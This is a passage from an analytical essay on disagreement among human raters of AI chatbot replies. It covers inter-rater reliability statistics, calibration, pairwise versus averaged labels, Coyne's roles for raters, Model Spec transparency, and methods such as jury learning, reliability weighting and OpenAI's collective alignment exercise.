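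A narrow range of scores also lowers the ICC. Suppose the raters' differences add a variance of 0.3 to the scores. If the replies vary little in quality, with a variance of 0.1, the ICC is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25. Adding some plainly dangerous replies might raise the variance in quality to 0.6 and the ICC to 0.67, even if the raters disagreed as much as before. A narrow range probably lowered the ICC for the harm scores, which clustered near the top of the scale. The psychiatrists' scores differed about as much on the likelihood of harm (0.47 points) as on relevance (0.49 points), yet the ICC was 0.161 for likelihood and 0.256 for relevance.

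### Whether more calibration would have helped

Jafari and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that longer discussion or adjudication would have resolved the disagreement. The psychiatrists had already been calibrated, and longer discussion might have made them conform instead of judging independently. The interviews suggested that they disagreed because their clinical outlooks differed, not because they had misunderstood the rubric, so adjudication would require someone to abandon their outlook. Adjudication also assumes that there is a right answer, but as B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response."

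The psychiatrists' calibration was limited. They had ninety minutes for eight factors, or about 11 minutes each, including practice. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which people learning to score motivational interviewing, a style of counselling, had 39 to 40 hours of training. Even then, agreement on some dimensions was only fair. The psychiatrists also didn't score any replies before the session, so nobody can tell whether it helped. The researchers don't report checking agreement once the main work had begun. Comparing scores for the first 30 replies would probably have shown that C had given about 28 scores of 2.

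The risk of conformity, the clash of outlooks and the lack of a right answer are better arguments, but they are reasons not to force agreement and don't show that agreement was impossible. C, for example, could have applied a rule that scored a referral 4 while still believing that a disclaimer matters. Jafari and colleagues partly concede the point in their limitations, writing that further refinement of the calibration might address the remaining differences. They also call their result an existence proof, meaning that experts can disagree this much in at least one careful study. Three people and one short session are enough to support that claim, but not to show that the disagreement is irreducible.

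They also argue that larger panels wouldn't resolve the disagreement. A larger panel would still make the average more reliable. If other psychiatrists resembled these three, averaging ratings from about eight of them would bring the ICC for active listening to 0.75, and boundaries would need about 32 to reach the same level. That reliability wouldn't show whether the average is a useful standard.

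### Averages and pairwise choices

If A gives a reply 4 for boundaries and C gives it 2, the average is 3. Under the rubric, a 3 is for a reply that says something like "I'm not a doctor" but is still a little too directive. Neither psychiatrist thought the reply was like that, so the average misrepresents both ratings. It would be a good estimate if each had made a random error around the same true score.

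Averaging treats severity and priorities alike, while a choice between two replies separates them. Suppose a rater combines two qualities into one score:

score = s + w × disclosure + (1 − w) × warmth

Here, s is the rater's severity (negative for a strict rater) and w is the weight they give to disclosing that the speaker is an AI. Reply X deserves 5 for disclosure and 2 for warmth, and reply Y deserves 2 for disclosure and 4 for warmth.

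| Rater | Reply X | Reply Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values disclosure (w = 0.6, s = 0) | 3.8 | 2.8 | X |
| Same priorities, one point stricter (w = 0.6, s = −1) | 2.8 | 1.8 | X |
| Values warmth (w = 0.2, s = 0) | 2.6 | 3.6 | Y |

The difference between a rater's two scores is 5w − 2, which does not depend on s. The first two raters' scores differ by one point on each reply, but both raters choose the same reply. The first and third raters make opposite choices, and correcting for severity would not change that. If a developer averages the first and third raters' scores, both replies get 3.2, even though each rater prefers one of them.

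Pairwise choices would therefore have removed much of the disagreement about boundaries, but partly by discarding C's view. C gave both replies a 2 in 85% of the possible pairs among the 360 replies. C would have had to choose between them on other grounds, and a developer who saw only the choices would not learn that C considered nearly every reply inadequate. That is a serious loss in safety work, where someone needs to know if both replies are unacceptable. C's priority would show up only in the few pairs where the model disclosed that it was an AI in just one reply.

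The cancellation also works only if severity is constant. A rater who already gives most replies a 5 has no room to score a better one higher, so two replies can tie even if the rater prefers one. Jafari and colleagues didn't collect pairwise choices, but they released the individual scores, so other researchers can check how often the psychiatrists ranked two replies in opposite orders.

### Where clinical experts agree

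Clinicians can agree when the subject is suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six licensed clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. Their overall alpha was 0.77, compared with 0.147 for the three psychiatrists. The clinicians had training and calibration, then filled in a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts. They also received feedback after every 30 conversations.

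Some of the difference may have other causes. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the evaluation, and Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that a shared workplace culture may have raised agreement. The conversations also varied more in quality, with 31% of ratings at "best practice" and 24% at "high potential for harm". When the clinicians disagreed, they most often split between those two extremes, because the worst item on the form determined the rating and one different answer could change it completely.

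Less training can be enough when raters are judging something visible in the text. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) gave three experts little or no training and asked them to rate supportive conversations. The experts agreed well on how much practical advice a reply gave (median weighted kappa 0.77) and on whether it explored the person's experiences (0.76), but poorly on whether it communicated an understanding of those experiences (0.29). Kumar and colleagues say this is because advice and questions are easy to see in the text, while raters have to guess at a speaker's intentions and a listener's feelings.

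That explanation accounts for much of the pattern but not all of it. The experts also agreed fairly well (0.66) on how much effort the writer had put in, which nobody can see directly. Perhaps they judged it by something visible, such as length. They agreed less (0.43) on whether the writer had paraphrased to show understanding, although paraphrasing is visible in the text.

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, found a similar contrast when two clinically trained raters coded 60 replies from GPT-5.6. Kappa was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for offering another way to see the situation and 0.40 for endorsing the user's own view of it. To judge endorsement, a rater must decide whether a sympathetic sentence accepts only the user's feelings or also their account of who was to blame. The researchers chose replies with both high and low endorsement, so a narrow range is unlikely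 to explain the lower kappa. With only 60 replies, however, the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64.

Raters sometimes disagree because the material contains too little of what they are asked to judge. Kiuchi and colleagues asked 15 counselling experts to rate simulated sessions in Japanese, without a calibration exercise. The single-rater ICC was between 0.20 and 0.26 on four measures, about the same as for the calibrated psychiatrists. On the fifth, how well the counsellor handled a client's arguments against changing, it was 0.03. The simulated clients rarely made such arguments, so the experts were scoring a skill that the counsellors had little chance to show.

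Anyone can see whether a reply mentions being an AI, so the psychiatrists' disagreement about boundaries was over how much to penalize a reply that doesn't. Raters will agree on questions like this only if someone has set the penalty in advance, as Spring Health did. Its rubric rates a chatbot that fails to disclose its AI status as "suboptimal" but with low potential for harm. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes Spring Health's evaluation, says the rubric will probably change more than any other part as views of best practice change. Clinicians using a later version could agree just as well on a different score for the same reply.

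## Whose standard raters should apply, and when to keep their disagreement

Someone has to choose a penalty like the one in Spring Health's rubric. Coyne argues that who should choose it depends on the raters' role. Raters may extend the designers' own judgement, supply evidence, or hold authority as representatives of the public.

### Three roles for raters

Raters who stand in for the designers label items as the designers would if they had time to look at every one. The designers can overrule any label they disagree with. InstructGPT's contractors mostly had this role.

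Designers have a reason to change their minds when raters supply evidence. The evidence may concern a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or a community's views, such as whether people would find a joke offensive. One pharmacist may know more about the dose than a thousand members of the public, but the larger group is a better guide to what the public finds offensive.

Raters who hold authority give the designers a reason to act, whether or not the raters are right. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. Raters have this authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the population and the developer has agreed to accept their decisions, so taking a rating job is not enough.

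| Role | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check labels | How to combine labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People likely to answer as the designers would | Which reply best fits company policy? | Gold labels, agreement between raters | Usually majority vote |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement between raters | Usually majority vote |
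| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community's views | Would most people find this offensive? | Avoid gold labels and agreement rates | Record the share giving each answer |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Avoid gold labels and agreement rates | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as the default |

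A developer who stops using gold labels and agreement rates can still catch careless raters with attention checks and repeated items. These test whether raters answered carefully, without requiring their answers to match anyone else's.

Coyne notes that people have more reason to accept losing a vote if they can expect to win on other issues. In the earlier example of ten candidates judging pairs of replies, the three who preferred information to caution lost on every contested pair. A panel that decides by majority and keeps outvoting the same minority gives that minority less reason to accept its decisions.

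### Why calibration to the designers defeats authority

Coyne calls it "flatly inconsistent" to combine authority with extension. A representative panel's decision carries weight because the panel reached it independently of the designers. The designers remove that independence when they choose panel members who agree with them, train the members on the designers' worked examples, or overrule members who deviate.

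Suppose a developer asks 1,000 randomly chosen people whether its chatbot should take a side in a political dispute, and 60% say yes. The developer then teaches them its policy of staying neutral, after which 95% say no. The 95% measures how well they learned the policy. If the developer announces that a representative panel chose neutrality, it presents its own decision as the public's and may escape some of the blame for any harm the policy does. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering".

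A developer can explain the rating screen or correct a factual mistake without taking away raters' authority to decide what to value, much as a judge explains the law to a jury. In practice, it is hard to train raters without also influencing their values, because an anchor example that explains "harmful" also shows which harms the designers have in mind. Coyne argues against calibrating raters to the designers, which leaves room for a panel to discuss cases among its members and write its own standard.

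Coyne argues that raters can have authority over a company even though it hires them and designs the whole process, and compares them to independent agencies, which governments create and then leave to make decisions. That comparison works only if the developer binds itself to the result, and Coyne acknowledges that developers seldom say explicitly that they have.

### Splitting the judgement by dimension

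Coyne advises developers to divide the judgement into separate dimensions and collect labels for each in a way that suits it, rather than choose one role for raters across a whole project. Tone can follow the designers' taste, since it has no correct answer and the product is theirs. Judging whether a dose is accurate requires evidence about facts, while judging whether song lyrics are offensive requires evidence about public opinion.

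Coyne assigns political controversies to representatives, including whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. The election has a factual winner, but Coyne thinks refusing to discuss it raises a question of democratic legitimacy. A developer who put accuracy first would treat the same question as one of fact. Deciding which role should judge a dimension can therefore itself be a value judgement.

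Even when the task is split, someone has to choose how much each dimension counts, and the two raters in the sleeping-medicine example disagreed about that choice. Coyne concedes this and suggests that the three roles apply to the weighting too. Who should decide remains an open question, but the weighting becomes a number that people can debate instead of a choice hidden in thousands of labels.

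### The case for one standard, and a reply

A developer that calibrates raters to its own standard remains responsible for the result. If its chatbot gives dangerous advice, the developer can't claim that it just followed the raters' views. Coyne counts this in favour of the extension role, because spreading the decision across raters may leave nobody clearly answerable for the harm.

A written standard is also much easier to criticise than the average of a hundred thousand unexplained choices. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a public reference point that people can understand, critique and help improve. Calibrating raters to the standard makes the model's behaviour more consistent, so users know what to expect and outsiders can check it against the rules. A fixed rule can also protect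 a minority better than a vote can. For example, a rule against slurs applies even if few of the raters belong to the group that a slur targets.

The best reply is that most of these benefits depend on publishing the standard raters actually use. Future of Life Institute's *Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) found no detailed specification for models from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. OpenAI does publish its Model Spec, but describes it as inherently underspecified. Raters' guidelines and calibration sessions fill the gaps, and outsiders rarely see either. Outsiders learned about Project Lily's guidelines, for example, only from a leak. People can therefore criticise the public document without knowing how raters apply it to the cases they care about.

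### The case for keeping disagreement, and a reply

If a calibration session persuades 40% of raters to label against their own view, nobody reading the labels later can tell that they held it. A developer who keeps the original labels can find out who disagreed, combine the labels differently, or train a model to present more than one position. Designers can also use an even split to identify a question that needs a policy or should be left to the user. In the Pell Grant example, the minority had far more at stake than the majority, and a developer who had removed the minority's labels would have had no reason to investigate who disagreed.

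The strongest objection to keeping disagreement in the data is that a chatbot still has to respond, so someone must eventually decide whose view it should follow. Some of the disagreement is also worthless. When one person scores the same greeting 10, 50 and 100, those scores don't represent three viewpoints. The data also includes only the views of people the developer hired. If Anthropic had kept every disagreement among its thirty or so regular raters, it would have learned more about those thirty Americans but little about the public.

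These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because a developer can calibrate raters on what a reply contains or omits, such as a wrong dose or a missing disclosure, and still let each rater decide how much that matters.

### Predicting a split

One way to keep disagreement in training is to have a model predict what share of people would prefer each reply. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained AI judges to do this even when they had only one label for each pair. The judge states a probability p that someone will prefer reply B, and training compares it with a single choice y, which is 1 for B and 0 for A. The reward is

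1 − (p − y)²

Suppose 60% of people prefer B. If a judge always gives p = 1, its reward is 1 for those people and 0 for the rest, an average of 0.60. If it gives p = 0.6, its reward is 0.84 for those people and 0.64 for the rest, an average of 0.76. No other value of p gives a higher average, so the judge does best by reporting the true split.

The researchers tested this on pairs with ten labels each. Their best trained version of Gemma 2, a small Google model, had a mean squared error of 0.076, compared with 0.107 when they asked the untrained model to reason and then state a probability. Rescaling the untrained model's probabilities reduced the error to 0.084, so training improved little on this simpler method. An error of 0.076 is still large. It corresponds to missing the observed split by about 28 percentage points, and chance variation among ten labels can explain at most a third of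 the squared error.

They also compared two ways to divide 50,000 labels among prompts. The judge trained on one label for each of 50,000 prompts did better than the judge trained on ten labels for each of 5,000. They attribute this to the greater variety of prompts, although the two judges were also trained with different methods.

All these labels came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that played a randomly chosen persona each time. The results show that a judge can learn a distribution of labels, but they don't establish that it can learn the distribution the public would give. GPT-4o predicted individual PRISM participants poorly even with a detailed profile, so simulated people are a doubtful substitute for real ones. In a separate test with human labels, the trained Gemma judge matched the majority of three experts on 73% of items, compared with 66% for GPT-4. That test did not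 measure whether the judge correctly estimates the size of the minority.

### Modelling each rater or group

Another approach is to predict each rater's choice separately. Coyne's example is jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022. Their system models every rater in a dataset and lets the developer choose which people or groups should decide a case, and in what proportions.

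Suppose 80% of one group would call a comment toxic, but only 30% of everyone else would. If the group makes up 10% of the jury, 35% of jurors call the comment toxic and it passes. If the group makes up half the jury, 55% do and it fails. Gordon and colleagues say that no classifier can make every user happy, so someone has to choose whose view prevails. The developer still makes that choice, but specifying the jury's make-up puts it on record.

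*Labels have Human Values* (Parappan and Henao, 2026) compared three models on the DICES safety ratings and on DIVE, a similar dataset for AI-generated images. One model learned only the majority label. Another had a separate output for each rater and averaged these outputs. The paper's own model learned an adjustment for each demographic group, with a penalty in training if its average predictions for a group differed from that group's labels. In the table, accuracy is the area under the curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the minority score measures how close predictions came to labels outside the majority.

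| Model | DICES accuracy | DICES minority score | DIVE accuracy | DIVE minority score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels only | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| One output per rater | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Adjustment per group | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

Separate outputs helped on DICES but barely on DIVE, and they can't directly represent someone who never rated anything. The group model did best, but it had an advantage because the researchers gave it each rater's groups before it predicted that rater's label. In use, someone would have to choose which group's labels to predict, as with choosing a jury. A model can also raise its minority score by becoming less confident in the majority label. Accuracy rose too, so lower confidence can't fully explain the improvement.

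The gain on Anthropic's preference data was smaller. The model correctly predicted 64% of choices, compared with 61% for the majority-label model. Parappan and Henao used the value categories that Obi and colleagues had assigned to those conversations. These categories mostly reflect a conversation's topic, so the gain is weak evidence about the raters' values.

### Weighting raters by reliability

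A developer can also keep every rater but give some of them more influence. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, assume that each pair of replies has a hidden true preference (reply A, reply B or a tie). Their procedure first estimates the true preferences from the labels. It then estimates how often each rater matches them, gives more weight to the raters who match more often in a new estimate, and repeats until the estimates settle. Pairs on which reliable raters agree then count for more in training.

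The researchers tested models on two automatic benchmarks, where an AI judge compares their replies with those of an older GPT-4 model. With MultiPref labels and Direct Preference Optimization, the weighting raised a small Llama model's win rate on one benchmark from 43.7% to 46.6% but lowered a small Qwen model's from 78.2% to 77.1%. Gains were larger with SimPO, another training method, which had performed very badly on HelpSteer2 without the weighting.

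The procedure also increased the share of MultiPref pairs classed as ties from 12% to 29%, and the researchers left ties out of training. Some of those pairs were probably too close to call. On others, raters may have held firm, opposite views, and dropping those pairs removes the contested questions that the other methods are meant to preserve. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, and the researchers used each label's position in the record as a stand-in for the rater's identity, so the improvement on that dataset can't be good evidence that the method finds reliable people.

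Huang and colleagues say that the hidden preference is a statistical summary and isn't meant to force a single correct answer. But the procedure scores raters by how closely they match this preference, so a careful minority can look unreliable.

The ten candidates from the earlier example split seven to three in favour of caution on 30 of their 100 pairs and agreed on the rest. If five of the ten are chosen at random to judge each pair, they will include all three of the minority on about one contested pair in twelve. A simple vote on those pairs favours the informative reply by 3 to 2.

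However, the cautious reply wins most of the other contested pairs, so the procedure gives the minority a reliability of about 0.7. Suppose the majority's is 0.95, which allows for a few slips. Ignoring ties, each majority vote for the cautious reply multiplies the odds that it is truly better by 0.95/0.05, or 19, and each minority vote against it divides those odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. If three minority raters outvote two majority raters on a pair, the odds still favour the cautious reply by 19² / 2.33³, or about 28 to 1.

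The procedure tracks different kinds of error for each rater, but distinguishes them only by whether the rater chose A, B or a tie. A and B are only names for the two replies, and either could be the cautious one, so a steady preference for the more informative reply looks the same as scattered mistakes. A safer measure would use how consistently raters label the same comparison when they see it again, or how accurately they answer questions of fact.

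Developers can also adjust the weights in the opposite direction, using a method by Ramesh and colleagues (2024), described by Coyne, that gives priority to the groups a model has served worst. This protects a minority whose preferences really differ, but if a group's labels are merely careless, the method prioritizes fitting that group's mistakes.

### Letting the public set the standard

The public could help write the standard instead of labelling replies. In Constitutional AI, the designers write principles and a language model applies them in place of human raters. In the collective version, as Coyne describes it, an outside group chosen to be representative picks the principles, so the model applies that group's judgement instead of the designers'.

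Consulting the public on a model's principles gives people a say in the wording but less control over how the model applies it. Two people can agree that a chatbot should be respectful and disagree about whether it should correct a user's religious belief. The model's reply in such cases depends on the meaning of "respectful" it learned from its training text. To check whether the people consulted share that meaning, a developer would have to show them the model's replies as well as the principles.

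In February 2025, OpenAI reported in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it had run pilot studies of public input to the spec, in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI said the studies had informed some changes but did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger exercise that August, with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Roughly a third lived in the United States, and everyone had to read English. Participants did not read the Spec. Each ranked four replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same replies according to the Spec, and participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy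 theories.

The 80% agreement is hard to interpret because the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, which OpenAI acknowledges probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from these learned preferences. Having the same model rank the replies without the Spec would show how much the Spec contributes.

The researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model drafted changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher drafted the changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want the chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automated method missed.

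OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company updated its guidelines on political content. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) lists a clarification that models may produce political content for a broad audience, and says that OpenAI did not adopt proposals on erotica or on political content tailored to particular people. Both summarize OpenAI's own announcement, so neither independently confirms it.

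In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence about public opinion and OpenAI kept the authority. One reason for OpenAI to keep it was that participants judged each reply in isolation, without considering, for example, what might happen if millions of people received tailored political messages. But OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant, and it acknowledges that heavy automation may weaken the process's legitimacy.

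In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released the criteria that participants had used to rank replies. After ranking, participants rated six possible criteria from −10 to 10 and could add their own. The full version has about 15 criteria per prompt, including some that conflict. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the model should avoid religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another is that it should include the relevant Islamic context. A shorter core version keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt, and for this prompt it includes neither of those two.

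To test the criteria, the researchers had 982 people, most of them earlier participants, rank new replies to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the reply with the higher score a little over 60% of the time, whichever version produced the score. The full version ordered 75% of pairs the same way as the crowd's average ranking, and the core version 76%. Hitzig and colleagues take this to mean that the core version keeps most of the signal, but they warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. Matching an average ranking is a poor test of what the minority lost, because the average already gives most weight to the majority.
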